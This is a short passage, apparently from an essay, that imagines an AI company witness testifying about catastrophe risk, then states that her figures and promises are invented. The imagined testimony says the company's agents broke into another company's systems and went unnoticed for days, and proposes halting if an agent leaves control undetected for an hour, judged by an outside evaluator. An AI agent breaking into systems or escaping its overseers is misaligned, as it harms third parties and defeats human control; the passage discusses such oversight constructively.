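> Nobody has measured the chance of a catastrophe. The evidence is limited, and experts disagree. We do know that our agents broke into another company's systems this year and that it took us days to find out. My guess is that the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is between 1% and 20% if companies carry on as they are, though some of my colleagues would give figures outside that range. While we are unsure, we continue development under tighter security. If that is a mistake, people outside the company will suffer most of the harm. We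 will stop if an agent leaves our control again and we fail to notice within an hour. An outside evaluator with access to our logs, not OpenAI, should tell you whether that has happened.

The range, the one-hour limit and the promise to stop are invented. A real witness would need her company's permission to offer them, and her lawyers would probably object to all of them. But the council could have asked why the limit was an hour and not a minute, and who would choose the evaluator.
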